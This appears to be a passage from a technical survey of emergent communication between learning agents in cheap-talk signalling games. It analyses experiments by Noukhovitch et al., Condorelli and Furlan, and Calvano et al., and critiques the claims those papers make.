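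Sending a number in the first task helps the teammates and requires only a few words from the sender. If a weighted reward replaced the individual one, a λ barely above 0 might therefore be enough to make sharing worthwhile, though that experiment did not include such a weighting.

### Why two end points cannot show the curve

The negotiation results at λ = 0 and λ = 1 are consistent with either a gradual rise in communication or a jump at any weight in between.

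Based on the rewards alone, conflict should decrease linearly as λ rises. Consider one unit that A values at u and B at v, with both values spread uniformly between 0 and 10. A wants to keep it if u > λv, and B wants it if v > λu. Both conditions hold with probability 1 − λ, so selfish agents always compete for the unit, agents with λ = 0.5 compete half of the time, and prosocial agents never do. But what the agents learn to tell each other could change with λ in a very different way.

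Peysakhovich and Lerer studied Stag Hunts, in which two players each choose between hunting, which is rewarding only if both do it, and foraging, which is safe. Suppose each player gets a reward of 2 for hunting together, 1 for foraging and −2 for hunting alone. An agent that gives its partner's reward a weight of λ should hunt if it expects its partner to hunt with a probability above 0.75/(1 + λ). That threshold falls smoothly from 0.75 for a selfish agent (λ = 0) to 0.375 for a prosocial one (λ = 1). But once learning settles, a pair either always hunts or always forages, and raising λ makes it more likely that the pair always hunts.

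Peysakhovich and Lerer tested only selfish and fully prosocial agents, which exchanged no messages. As they varied the risk of cooperating, payoffs changed quite smoothly in games where agents could cooperate for longer or shorter streaks, but less smoothly in games where the main choice was between always and never cooperating.

Learning can settle into either babbling or an informative code. If a negotiation experiment found that symbols carried half as much information on average at λ = 0.5 as at λ = 1, every pair of agents might have a coarse code, as the Crawford–Sobel model predicts, or half the pairs might have a full code and the rest none. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to do many training runs at each weight and report individual results as well as the average.

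## A game that turns conflict up by degrees

In 2021, Noukhovitch and colleagues also trained agents on a sender-receiver game in which a single number sets the degree of conflict. They tested seven values of that number, from identical interests to complete opposition.

### Two targets on a circle

The sender sees its own target, a point drawn at random from a circle. The receiver's target is b degrees further around the circle, but the receiver sees neither target. It gets one message from the sender, then picks a point on the circle. Each agent's loss is the smaller angle between that point and its own target, so no loss exceeds 180°. The bias b ranges from 0° to 180° in steps of 30°.

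In the Crawford–Sobel model, a receiver without information can limit its loss by choosing the middle of the scale. A circle has no middle, so every uninformed guess is equally good. The angle between such a guess and a random target is equally likely to be anything from 0° to 180°, so each agent's baseline loss averages 90°, whatever the bias.

The geometry also limits how well the two agents can do together. Travelling from the sender's target to the receiver's by way of the chosen point covers a distance equal to the sum of the two losses. That route cannot be shorter than the direct one, so

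Lₛ + Lᵣ ≥ b

The two agents' losses sum to b whenever the chosen point lies on the shorter arc between their targets. At b = 180°, the targets are opposite each other, so a point x degrees from one is 180 − x degrees from the other. The losses then always sum to 180°, and one agent can gain only what the other loses.

Silence costs the pair 180° in total, so the most they can gain together is 180 − b.

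| Bias b | Lowest possible total loss | Largest joint gain over silence | Each agent's loss if they split the lowest total evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 180° | 0° |
| 30° | 30° | 150° | 15° |
| 60° | 60° | 120° | 30° |
| 90° | 90° | 90° | 45° |
| 120° | 120° | 60° | 60° |
| 150° | 150° | 30° | 75° |
| 180° | 180° | 0° | 90° |

A pair can reach the lowest total loss even with vague messages. Suppose b = 90° and the sender has four messages, one for each quarter of the circle. If the receiver picks the point 45° beyond the middle of the indicated quarter, that point always lies between the two targets, so the total is exactly 90° and each agent loses 45° on average. A selfish receiver would instead pick the point 90° beyond the middle, which is the average position of its own target. This lowers its average loss to 22.5° and raises the sender's to 90°.

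Moving the targets apart increases the conflict in even steps, which varying a reward weight λ on the receiver's loss would not do. Between the targets, moving the chosen point 1° towards the sender's target reduces the sender's loss by 1° and increases the receiver's by 1°. A sender that gives the receiver's loss any weight below 1 therefore still does best with the point exactly on its own target. At λ = 1, all the points on the shorter arc between the targets become equally good for it.

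### Training the pairs

Both agents were small neural networks with two hidden layers. The sender took its target as input, assigned a probability to each symbol in a fixed vocabulary, and sampled one. The receiver deterministically mapped that symbol to a point on the circle. The symbols had no meaning at the start.

Each agent trained only on its own loss. The receiver's loss depends directly on the point it picks, so the training algorithm could calculate which way to move that point. The sender's choice between symbols offers no such direction, so it learned with REINFORCE, the trial-and-error method that trained the negotiators, along with an entropy bonus for exploration. Its learning signal was noisier than the receiver's because it learned only from the result of the symbol it sent, without seeing how the others would have done.

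Results in this kind of training depend heavily on hyperparameters, the settings researchers fix before a run, such as learning rates and vocabulary size. Noukhovitch and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each bias, averaged results over five random seeds, and reported the combination with the lowest total loss.

### The total loss rose with the bias

The best total loss rose as the bias grew. At low and moderate bias, selfish agents learned to share useful information with standard methods, which Cao and colleagues' selfish negotiators had failed to do. At a bias of 120°, information transfer was chaotic and negligible. Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that "communication is proportional to cooperation".

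The rise in total loss is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the lowest possible total rises too. Suppose the receiver learned exactly where its target was at every bias. The messages would carry just as much information at 150° as at 30°, yet the total loss would climb in a straight line from 0° to 180°. To separate worse communication from a harder game, one could divide the pair's gain by the largest gain available:

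(180 − total loss) / (180 − b)

This share would stay at 1 for a perfectly informed receiver at every bias below 180°. A pair with a total loss of 120° would score 0.33 at b = 0° but 1 at b = 120°. Another option is to measure the mutual information between the sender's target and its symbol, which does not depend on the losses.

The breakdown at 120° doesn't have this problem, and it is evidence against reading "proportional" literally. At that bias the agents could still gain a combined 60°, a third of what agents with identical interests can gain. Proportional communication would have captured a good part of that gain, but the trained pairs captured almost none.

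One possible reason is that 120° is the first bias in the series at which an exploited sender would do better by sending random symbols. If the receiver hits its own target, the sender loses exactly b. Random symbols would give the sender an average loss of 90°, so switching to them would hurt it at b = 60° and help it at b = 120°. The sender could reduce its loss further by shifting its code so that the receiver's replies land on the sender's target, but a noisy learner may drift into randomness before it finds the right shift. This conjecture fits the result, but other explanations may fit as well.

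### Why the agents cannot settle on a code

Noukhovitch and colleagues did not work out the game's equilibria. The Crawford–Sobel partitions don't carry over directly, because they rely on a scale with two ends.

Intervals on a circle can't each be 4b longer than the last, because going all the way round leads back to the first interval, which would then have to be longer than itself.

The argument can be made exact for the circle game. Suppose the receiver answers each message with one fixed point, and at least two of these points differ. The sender picks the message whose point is nearest to its target, so the targets behind each point form an arc reaching halfway to the neighbouring points on both sides. Call the gap to the next point clockwise gₙ and the gap to the previous one gₙ₋₁. The middle of the arc then lies (gₙ − gₙ₋₁)/4 clockwise of the point. The receiver wants to be b clockwise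 of that middle. Its point is already the best one only if

gₙ = gₙ₋₁ − 4b

Each gap must therefore be 4b smaller than the one before. With any positive bias b, even 1°, the first gap would have to be smaller than itself after a full turn, which is impossible. So a receiver that gives fixed answers has no equilibrium in which the messages affect what it does.

Well before the experiment, the economics paper *Divergencia de intereses e informatividad de los mensajes* (Filipovich, 2008) analysed the same arrangement of targets on a circle, but with losses equal to the squared distance. In that game too, no equilibrium divides the circle into intervals, and if different messages lead to different responses, no message can reveal the state exactly.

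Some communication remains possible in that version even when the two agents' targets are opposite each other. In one equilibrium, the sender uses the same message for two opposite states, so the receiver learns that its target is one of two opposite points, but not which. It tosses a coin between the two places a quarter turn away from both, and is always 90° off. Each agent's squared loss is then 8,100, compared with an average of 10,800 without messages. Both gain because squared loss rises so steeply for large misses that a guaranteed moderate miss is better than a gamble.

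Filipovich argues that this is the most informative equilibrium one could hope for, although the paper doesn't formally define informativeness. The abstract of an earlier version, *Cheap Talk on the Circle* (Filipovich, 2007), more cautiously states that a higher bias *can* go with more informative equilibria, the reverse of the Crawford–Sobel pattern.

The gain disappears in the game that the neural networks played, where the loss is the angle itself. The receiver's angles to two opposite points always add up to 180°, so its average loss is 90° wherever it goes. The message still narrows the target down to two points, but neither agent benefits.

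Small conflicts also have different effects on a circle than on the Crawford–Sobel scale. *Pure communication between agents with close preferences* (Spector, 2000) showed that the most informative equilibrium approaches full information as the players' preferences converge. *Failure of communication despite close preferences* (Spector, 2002) identified a class of cheap-talk games in which communication may fail even when preferences are very close. According to Filipovich, the first result applies to the scale and the second to the circle.

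The theory of this game does not predict the smooth decline that the experiment is often taken to confirm. If trained pairs passed on information at a bias of 30° or 60°, with receivers that gave fixed answers, they were not in equilibrium. Noukhovitch and colleagues note that training did not converge.

Agents can keep communicating without ever settling on a fixed code. Suppose b = 30° and the sender has four messages, one for each quarter of the circle. The receiver answers each message with its own average target, which is 30° beyond the middle of that quarter. For some of the sender's targets near the edges of the quarters, the neighbouring message now works better. Once the sender has switched messages for all of these targets, the four quarters have turned by 30°. The receiver then moves its four points another 30°, the sender switches again, and the code rotates around the circle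 for ever.

During this chase, the agent that moved last loses 22.5° on average and the other loses 32.5°. If they take turns moving last, each loses 27.5° on average, far below the 90° they would lose without communicating. The messages stay informative throughout, although their meanings keep changing.

The same calculation at b = 120° gives losses of 22.5° and 120°, or about 71° each when averaged over turns. Agents that took turns adapting perfectly to each other would therefore both still do better than with silence at the bias where the trained pairs broke down. Real learners adjust in small, noisy steps while their partners are also changing, so the breakdown probably reflects the learning as much as the conflict.

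### A sender that would have done better with silence

In another run, Noukhovitch and colleagues let the sender send a continuous number instead of a symbol. The receiver learned to read its own target from the message, and its loss fell, but the sender's loss was higher than it would have been without a channel. This counts as manipulation that benefited the receiver.

When the receiver is perfectly informed, the sender's loss is b. The sender therefore does worse than under silence only when b is above 90°, and does better when b is below 90°.

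The sender could not easily escape this situation, because a learner compares the messages it could send, given how the receiver currently responds, and never directly compares having a channel with not having one. At each moment the sender's best move is to shift its code, and the receiver then adjusts to the new code.

Who does better in such a chase depends largely on who adapts faster, because the chosen point ends up near the faster learner's target. As long as the point lies between the two targets, moving it by one degree gains one agent exactly as much as the other loses, so their total loss stays at b. The receiver probably had an advantage, since its training signal was more direct.

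An appendix to the paper suggests that part of the exploitation came from how the sender's network learned variance. A sender with continuous messages learns the average of the number it sends and the variance, which measures how much that number varies at random. When the researchers had the network learn the logarithm of the variance instead, most of the manipulation disappeared. A plausible reason is that a small step in the logarithm multiplies the variance, so the sender can quickly make its messages noisy, which protects it when the bias is above 90°.

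The incentives were the same in both versions, but a researcher who ran only the first might have concluded that receivers exploit senders when interests diverge, and one who ran only the second that they rarely do.

### Squaring the losses

Because the total loss cannot detect this kind of exploitation, Noukhovitch and colleagues propose comparing runs by the sum of the squared losses. For any two losses,

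Lₛ² + Lᵣ² = ½(Lₛ + Lᵣ)² + ½(Lₛ − Lᵣ)²

The first term grows with the agents' total loss, and the second grows with the difference between their losses. Among outcomes with the lowest total, the sum of the two terms is smallest when each agent loses b/2. The table shows the criterion applied to average losses at two levels of bias.

| Outcome | Total loss, b = 120° | Sum of squares, b = 120° | Total loss, b = 150° | Sum of squares, b = 150° |
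|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 120° | 7,200 | 150° | 11,250 |
| Receiver hits its own target | 120° | 14,400 | 150° | 22,500 |
| Silence | 180° | 16,200 | 180° | 16,200 |

The criterion gives different scores to the first two rows, which have the same total loss. It ranks full exploitation below silence only when b² exceeds 16,200, which means a bias above about 127°. This holds at 150°, but at 120° exploitation still scores better than silence, even though the sender loses 30° more than it would without messages.

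So a good score doesn't rule out manipulation. It also doesn't show which agent is worse off, since the formula is symmetric in the two agents. Comparing each agent's own loss with 90° shows whether there is manipulation and which agent it hurts.

The result also depends on whether the losses are squared before or after averaging. If they are squared in each round and then averaged, silence scores 21,600, and full exploitation beats it up to a bias of about 147°. This version also penalises a pair that takes turns at winning, because their losses are unequal in each round even if their averages are equal.

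Two selfish agents would not keep to the even split that the criterion favours, because a receiver that can work out the midpoint between the targets can also work out its own target, and would do better to go there. In runs with an even split, the two agents' adjustments therefore happened to balance. Choosing settings by this criterion is a reasonable way to find such runs, but it doesn't show that selfish learners tend towards an even split.

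### How far the proportionality claim holds

Choosing the settings raises a similar problem for the main result. The researchers picked the combination with the lowest total loss out of 100 and then reported that loss. The best of many noisy results is usually partly lucky. If 100 results are normally distributed around a true average, the lowest lies about 2.5 standard deviations below it. Suppose the pairs at some bias passed on nothing lasting, but their changing codes left their total losses scattered around 180° with a standard deviation of 10°. The best combination would then have a total of about 155°, which would look like modest communication. Averaging over five seeds reduces the scatter but doesn't remove the selection effect, whereas rerunning the winning settings with fresh seeds would.

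At 180° the total is 180° whatever the agents do, so the effect cannot occur and the result there is not evidence about learning.

Another problem is that, although each agent trained on its own loss, the search chose both agents' settings to minimize their combined loss. Learning rates chosen this way can partly substitute for shared interests. For example, a sender that learns very slowly hardly changes its code, so the receiver can follow it easily. The sender then behaves almost as if it had promised to keep the code. If each agent's owner tuned only for their own side, the agents might end up with quite different learning rates and worse communication.

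The search ran separately at each bias, so the seven points may differ in learning rate and vocabulary size as well as in the degree of conflict. A fairer comparison would use the same settings for all seven biases, or show the full spread of the 100 results at each.

None of this does much to weaken the more modest claim that selfish agents with partly conflicting interests can learn to communicate through standard training. One reliable setting is enough to establish it, and the earlier literature had reported only failures. It is also plausible that closer interests make useful communication easier to learn, since the agents have more to gain and a sender below 90° has no reason to prefer silence.

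The shape of the decline is much less certain. The total loss would have risen steadily even if communication had not changed, and communication broke down while a third of the maximum gain was still available. It is also unclear whether the pairs that did communicate would have continued to. They had no informative equilibrium to settle into, so a pair that looks successful when training stops may have a code that is still moving around the circle. Only longer runs could show whether the code keeps moving or eventually breaks down.

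## Simple learners in the classic cheap-talk game

The circle game had no informative equilibrium, so nobody could compare the trained agents' messages with an exact prediction. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, returned to the Crawford–Sobel game, where theory gives an exact prediction at every bias. They also replaced the neural networks with much simpler learners, each a table of numbers. The design and results described here come from their June 2024 revision.

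### Two tables that learn from reward

The state θ is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, each equally likely. The sender sees it and picks one of six messages, which have no meaning or order at the start. The receiver sees the message and picks one of eleven actions a, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The receiver earns −(a − θ)² and the sender earns −(a − θ − b)², as in the standard model.

The sender's table has a row for each state and a column for each message, for 36 entries. Each entry estimates the reward from sending that message in that state. The receiver's table has a row for each message and a column for each action, for 66 entries. The agents have no information about the rules or each other, and these estimates are their only record of past games.

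An agent facing situation s (a state for the sender, a message for the receiver) picks option a with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ)

where Q(s, a) is the table entry and τ, the temperature, controls exploration. At a high temperature the agent picks almost at random, and near zero it almost always picks the option with the highest estimate. The temperature starts at 0.1 and falls by 0.0005% per game, so it takes about 920,000 games to reach 0.001.

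After each game, each agent changes only the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward and α, the learning rate, is 0.1. Suppose b = 0.05 and the state is 0.4. The sender picks the third message and the receiver answers with 0.6. The sender wanted 0.45, so it earns −0.15² = −0.0225. The receiver wanted 0.4, so it earns −0.2² = −0.04. If the sender's entry for the third message in state 0.4 was −0.06, it becomes

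−0.06 + 0.1 × (−0.0225 + 0.06) = −0.05625

If the receiver's entry for action 0.6 after the third message was −0.02, it becomes −0.022. The sender is now slightly more likely to repeat the message in that state, and the receiver is slightly less likely to respond to it with 0.6.

The effect of the sender's update depends on the temperature. At 0.1, the update raises the odds of the third message against any other by about 4%. At 0.001, it multiplies those odds by about 42. Because the temperature falls during training, the agents can still drop a code they found by chance early on, but later they are practically committed to it.

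Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 evenly spaced levels of bias from 0 to 0.5. Each simulation stopped once both agents' choice probabilities had changed by less than 0.1% for 10,000 games in a row, which usually took less than a million games. They used the same settings at every bias and showed the whole spread of outcomes, which avoids the selection problem of the circle experiment.

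Condorelli and Furlan deliberately left out memory, because agents that remember past games can reward and punish each other, which allows outcomes that the one-shot model excludes. They want their results to represent a large population whose members meet anonymously, but they simulated fixed pairs, in which each agent had to agree on a code only with its partner.

### What theory allows with six states

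With six states, as in Wolitzky's example with four, full honesty is an equilibrium if the bias b is at most half the gap between neighbouring states. The gap here is 0.2, so the limit is b = 0.1. If the receiver believes every report, the sender loses b² by telling the truth and (0.2 − b)² by claiming the next state up, and these losses are equal at b = 0.1.

The coarser equilibria work as in the continuous model, with the sender revealing only which group of neighbouring states the true one belongs to. The receiver answers with the group's average, which is always one of its eleven actions. Take two neighbouring groups, the lower with k states and the upper with m. The highest state in the lower group must not prefer the upper group's message, and the lowest state in the upper group must not prefer the lower group's. Working out the averages turns these two requirements into

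20b − 2 ≤ m − k ≤ 20b + 2

The continuous model's fixed difference of 4b equals 20b steps of 0.2. On the grid, m − k can differ from 20b by up to two states. Under full honesty m − k is always 0, so 20b can be at most 2, which again limits b to 0.1.

Above b = 0.3, the upper group would need at least five more states than the lower one. That requires at least seven states, one in the lower group and six in the upper. The game has only six, so babbling is the only equilibrium.

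The table lists the partition equilibria that matter most. "Information" is mutual information on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Group sizes, lowest states first | Range of bias | Information | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (full honesty) | 0 to 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 to 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.017 |
| 2, 4 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.037 |
| 1, 5 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.067 |
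| 6 (babbling) | any | 0 | 0.117 |

When b is between 0.1 and 0.15, the best equilibrium for both agents has groups of 1, 2 and 3. The groups are 2 and 4 when b is between 0.15 and 0.2, and 1 and 5 when it is between 0.2 and 0.3. Many more partitions satisfy the condition when b is below 0.1. At b = 0.075, for example, ten do, compared with four just above 0.1.

### Where the learners ended up

All runs in the baseline experiment met the stopping rule. But choices tend to freeze as exploration fades, whether or not they are good, so Condorelli and Furlan also compared each agent's final strategy with the best reply to its partner's. Most runs had reached an equilibrium. The exceptions clustered around the bias at which full honesty stops being an equilibrium and the bias at which babbling becomes the only one. Even there, an agent could have gained only about 0.00085 on average by switching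 to its best reply, compared with the receiver's loss of 0.117 under babbling.

The strategies nearly always divided the states into groups of neighbouring states. Gordon and colleagues had to assume a built-in order on the messages in their theory of best replies, but the agents found this structure without one.

Mutual information fell as the bias rose. This measure depends only on the sender's behavior, but the receiver's reward was also above the babbling level wherever the learned messages were informative, so the receiver was using them. Since the agents mostly settled on one of a few partitions, the amount of information changed in jumps between equilibria. The smooth decline in the continuous theory requires a continuous range of states.

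At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, play settled on either the best equilibrium or the second-best one. This contradicts the expectation, supported by several theories of equilibrium selection, that players will reach the most informative equilibrium. It is still a strong result for such simple learners. Condorelli and Furlan summarise it as "substantial information transmission" wherever babbling is not the only equilibrium. Above 0.2 that slightly overstates the result, because the second-best equilibrium there is babbling, which transmits no information.

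The learners fell further short of the best equilibrium when the bias was below 0.1. Full honesty is an equilibrium up to that point, but they were fully honest only when the bias was close to zero. As it grew, they moved through less and less informative equilibria. At about 0.05 they reached the partition with groups of 1, 2 and 3, which is the best one just above 0.1.

These learners did not need the extra training terms that Eccles and colleagues used to get agents out of babbling. The receiver's range of actions may have helped. Unlike in a two-state guessing game, even a slightly informative message can be useful here, because the receiver can shift its action by one step once the message moves the average state by more than 0.05. The random initial values in the tables may already move the average by that much.

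### Why information drops before theory requires it

Condorelli and Furlan attribute the drop to the sender's incentives. They argue that the sender's preference for the best equilibrium weakens as the bias grows, and that play falls to the second-best one when the sender is nearly indifferent between the two. They infer this from the sender's rewards, which change more smoothly than the receiver's as the bias rises.

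This explanation needs a correction. The sender's average loss exceeds the receiver's by b² in every partition, so the sender's preference between two partitions does not depend on the bias. Moving from groups of 1, 2 and 3 states to groups of 2 and 4 raises each agent's average loss by 0.02, whether b is 0.11 or 0.14. The sender's rewards probably look smoother because they also include the b² loss, which grows steadily with the bias, and because Condorelli and Furlan plotted them on a longer scale.

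In the equilibrium with groups of 1, 2 and 3 states, the receiver's actions are 0, 0.3 and 0.8. A sender in state 0 prefers the low message to the middle one, but this preference weakens as the bias b approaches 0.15. The sender loses b² with the low message and (0.3 − b)² with the middle one, so the low message is better by 0.09 − 0.6b. This advantage is 0.03 at b = 0.1, 0.006 at b = 0.14 and zero at b = 0.15.

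Suppose b = 0.14 and the sender, misled by noisy estimates, starts using the middle message in state 0. The table shows what happens if each agent then adjusts to the other.

| Step | States behind each message in use | Receiver's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 / 0.2, 0.4 / 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0, 0.3, 0.8 |
| State 0 moves to the middle message | 0, 0.2, 0.4 / 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| State 0.4 moves to the high message | 0, 0.2 / 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.1, 0.7 |

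After the first move, the receiver lowers its answer to the middle message to 0.2. A sender in state 0 wants 0.14, so it now does better with this message than with its old one, which reinforces the mistake. A sender in state 0.4 wants 0.54, which is closer to 0.8 than to 0.2, so it switches too. The agents end up in the equilibrium with groups of 2 and 4, the second-best at this bias. They have no similar way back, because no agent gains by changing a message alone.

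The same reasoning may explain why the learners give up full honesty so early. At b = 0.05, a sender that exaggerates by one state loses 0.02 more than an honest one. In the equilibrium with groups of 1, 2 and 3 states, the sender loses at least 0.06 by making any mistake. Noise can therefore disrupt full honesty much more easily than that equilibrium.

The grouping that replaced it is also the one the continuous model suggests. At b = 0.05, that model's cut points are 0.13 and 0.47, which divide the six states into groups of 1, 2 and 3. So in this range the learners came closer to the continuous model's prediction than to the best equilibrium of their own game, which exists only because the grid rules out small lies. One matching point is weak evidence for this reading, and other causes could produce the same drop.

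### More exploration, fewer messages, other losses

To check whether the outcome depended on their settings, Condorelli and Furlan tried 25 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with learning rates from 0.025 to 0.4. The agents settled after about 200,000 games when exploration declined fastest, and after about 3.2 million when it declined slowest.

More exploration made runs more likely to end in an equilibrium and brought outcomes closer to the best one. Intermediate learning rates worked best. The shortfall from the best equilibrium therefore depends partly on how long the agents explore, not only on their incentives.

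The number of messages affected what the agents communicated only when it was too small. With three messages instead of six, the agents could still form groups of one, two and three states, so little changed where the best equilibrium needed no more than three messages. The results were also less noisy because there was less to learn. At lower biases, three messages were too few, and the agents tended to settle on the most informative equilibrium that three allowed. At zero bias, for example, the best they can do is sort the states into three pairs. With nine messages, the sender learned to avoid the extra ones, and training took longer.

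Changing the number of actions from 11 to 21 also made little difference. With nine actions, the main pattern held, but the comparison is less exact because some group averages no longer match an available action. The receiver can then have two equally good replies, and the best equilibrium may change.

The results carried over to games with three and nine states. The limits shift with the gap between states, which is 0.5 and 0.125 respectively. Half of it gives the highest bias at which full honesty is an equilibrium, 0.25 with three states and 0.0625 with nine. Babbling becomes the only equilibrium at the bias where even a sender in state 0 no longer wants to separate itself from all the others. If the gap is g, the other states average (1 + g)/2, so this happens above

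b = (1 + g)/4

which is 0.375 with three states, 0.3 with six and about 0.28 with nine. As the grid becomes finer, the limit approaches the continuous model's 1/4. Play was noisier with nine states, since each table had more entries and the agents visited each one less often before exploration faded.

Condorelli and Furlan also replaced the squared loss with the absolute distance and with its fourth power, and both gave results similar to the original. In the circle game, however, the choice of loss does make a difference. Condorelli and Furlan did not test senders with a downward bias or losses of a very different shape, but they strongly suspect that neither would change the main result.

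### A receiver that did worse than with no messages

In the last set of variations, the six states were no longer equally likely. When probability increased steadily with the state, the results roughly matched the most optimistic theoretical prediction. When it decreased, with state 0 six times as likely as state 1, unexpectedly the receiver earned less than it would have under babbling and the sender earned more.

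A receiver that always gives its best reply cannot lose by listening, so this one must have responded badly, in a way that benefited the sender. Condorelli and Furlan write that the sender "seems able to manipulate the receiver", although theory rules this out. They say they have no convincing explanation, but tentatively suggest that the receiver may have several equally good actions even when the sender's strategy is a partition, which would let it drift towards the ones the sender prefers.

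A simple calculation counts against the suggestion in this form. The six states can form 21 groups of neighbours, including single states. Under the decreasing probabilities, no group has an average exactly halfway between two available actions, so the receiver always has a single best reply to a partition. Exact ties could arise only if the sender mixed its messages in some other way.

Near-ties between actions are a more promising explanation, at least for biases so high that messages should carry no information. The average state is now 1/3, so a receiver without information does best with action 0.3. Choosing 0.4 lowers its expected reward by only 0.0033, whereas choosing 0.2 lowers it by 0.0167. When all states are equally likely, the best action is 0.5, and a one-step mistake in either direction lowers expected reward by 0.01.

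The learner's estimates are too rough to separate 0.3 from 0.4 reliably. Each new reward gets a weight of 10%, so a past reward's weight falls below 1% after 23 updates, and the estimate rests mostly on a couple of dozen recent games. Random variation in those games can easily exceed the 0.0033 difference in average reward between the two actions. The receiver's most likely mistake is therefore to aim too high, which is what an upward-biased sender wants. At b = 0.4, a move from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the sender's average reward by about 0.077.

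If this is what happened, the messages played no part in the harm, and the sender did not manipulate the receiver. A run without a communication channel would settle this. If the receiver makes the same mistake without messages, the sender is not responsible for it.

Condorelli and Furlan rely partly on this exception in their conclusions. Based on their robustness tests, they suggest that in games where the sender and receiver prefer different equilibria, communication would persist and "favour the sender". One unexplained result is weak evidence for this. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' continuous-message runs, the receiver had the advantage, so which side benefits may depend on the details of learning.

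### How the claim changed, and where it stands

The first version of the paper, from 2023, used 21 states and reported that the agents' communication matched the optimal equilibrium. The June 2024 revision uses six states and reports that the communication matches either the optimal equilibrium or the second-best one. The revision keeps the exception with decreasing probabilities, without a firm explanation.

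The coarser, six-state grid makes a shortfall easier to see. At b = 0.11, the best partition of 21 states has groups of 7 and 14, and the next best has groups of 6 and 15. The receiver's expected losses in the two differ by only 0.005, compared with a corresponding difference of 0.02 with six states. Learners that often stopped one equilibrium short of the best would therefore have looked nearly optimal in the earlier, 21-state design. The later claim is weaker but more precise, and it is the one to rely on.

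The paper does not seem to have appeared in a journal, and Furlan's University of Warwick page still listed it as a working paper in July 2026. The code is public, but nobody appears to have published an independent replication, so the evidence for the main finding comes from one team. That evidence includes 101,000 baseline runs and many variations.

Condorelli and Furlan also write that human subjects tend to communicate slightly less than the most informative equilibrium allows, so simple learning seems to fit the data better than equilibrium does. But one of the two experiments they cite for this, by Cai and Wang (2006), is titled *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, which suggests the opposite.

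Condorelli and Furlan are also concerned about collusion between pricing or bidding algorithms. In some American spectrum auctions, bidders seem to have used the last digits of their bids as a code to avoid competing for the same licences. Condorelli and Furlan argue that if simple algorithms can learn to use a message channel, more complex ones might find hidden channels like this on their own. Their experiment makes this plausible but doesn't test it, because it gave the agents a channel and rewarded both directly for using it well.

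Both agents in these runs adapted slowly and gradually explored less, which gave them time to settle together. When only the sender learns and the receiver always gives its best reply, as in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, learning under conflicting interests never settles.

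## A learning sender facing a receiver that always responds best

The two learners that Condorelli and Furlan simulated adapted at the same speed and nearly always settled into an equilibrium. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, released in February 2026, the economists Emilio Calvano, Clemens Possnig and Juha Tolvanen let only the sender learn. Their receiver always knows the sender's current strategy and gives the best reply to it. The economists give a proof that such a pair never settles when the two sides' interests conflict, but in their simulations both sides earned more than in any equilibrium.

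The main example in *The Algorithmic Advantage* is a rental platform that suggests prices to hosts. The platform's algorithm adjusts in response to feedback, while the hosts quickly work out how to read its suggestions. Each host is one of many, so none of them tries to train the algorithm. The University of Waterloo's repository listed the paper as an unreviewed preprint in June 2026.

### What the receiver does with an unused message

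The game is the standard one with K evenly spaced states from 0 to 1 and as many messages. The sender keeps a table of estimated rewards and updates one entry per game, as in the two-learner study. In state θ it sends message m with probability

(1 − ε)·μ(θ, m) + ε/K

Here μ is the same temperature-based rule as before, and ε is the chance that the sender ignores its estimates and picks a message at random. Neither the temperature τ nor ε ever falls to zero, so every message always has some chance of being sent in every state.

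The receiver responds to each message with the expected state given that message, taking into account that the sender sometimes picks messages at random. If the sender uses a message only when picking at random, every state is equally likely given that message, so the receiver responds with 0.5. Most of the results when rewards conflict depend on this response.

Calvano and colleagues prove that if learning settles, it settles close to an equilibrium. The distance shrinks as τ and ε get smaller.

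### Why babbling unravels when interests agree

At zero bias, babbling is an equilibrium, but this sender cannot stay there. Suppose there are 21 states and the sender uses all messages equally often in every state, so the receiver answers each with 0.5. If the sender then happens to use one message twice as often in state 0.2 as elsewhere, the receiver's best answer to that message falls to 0.486. The sender's loss from the message drops from 0.09 to 0.082 in state 0.2 and rises from 0.09 to 0.098 in state 0.8, so it uses the message more in the first state and less in the second. Both changes lower the answer further, and the message comes to stand for low states.

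The same logic rules out many other equilibria. Calvano and colleagues prove that learning can settle only on equilibria where the states that share a message are neighbours and the middle state, 0.5, shares its messages with no other state. If the middle state shared a message with other states and the receiver answered it with, say, 0.4, the sender would do better in the middle state by sending an unused message.

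Neighbouring groups must also differ in size by at most one state. Suppose states 0, 0.05 and 0.1 share a message and 0.15 has its own. The receiver answers the first message with 0.05 and the second with 0.15, so a sender in state 0.1 is indifferent between them. If it uses the second message even occasionally, the answer to that message moves towards 0.1 and the answer to the first moves away from it. The sender soon switches completely, which leaves two groups of two.

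These conditions set a lower bound on how much the messages convey. With 21 states, the worst arrangement they allow has the middle state alone and groups of 1, 2, 3 and 4 states on each side of it. The receiver's expected loss is then 0.0018, compared with 0.0917 under babbling, so messages remove 98% of the loss. This bound holds from any starting point, and some starting points reach it. It would be 90% with five states, and it rises towards 100% as the grid gets finer, because the largest possible group grows only with the square root of K. The proof assumes an odd number of states, so that there is a middle one.

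The 98% refers to payoffs. Mutual information, on a scale from 0 to 1, is only 0.68 for the same arrangement, because the receiver often doesn't learn the exact state. This lowers its payoff only slightly, since the states it confuses are close together. Calvano and colleagues prefer the payoff measure because some information is useless to the receiver. For example, a sender might use one message for states 0 and 1 and another for every state in between. The messages are informative, but the receiver's best response to both is 0.5.

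They ran 1,000 simulations from a babbling start and 1,000 from full honesty, with τ falling to 0.0001 and ε fixed at 0.001, and all 2,000 settled.

| Starting strategy | Lowest share of possible surplus | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 98.0% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Full honesty | 98.5% | 99.5% | 99.7% |

### How a cautious receiver leads the sender to exaggerate

None of these runs ended in full honesty, even when the sender started there. The reason is exploration. If the sender is honest except when it picks at random, the receiver's best answer to the message for state θ is

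(1 − ε)θ + ε/2

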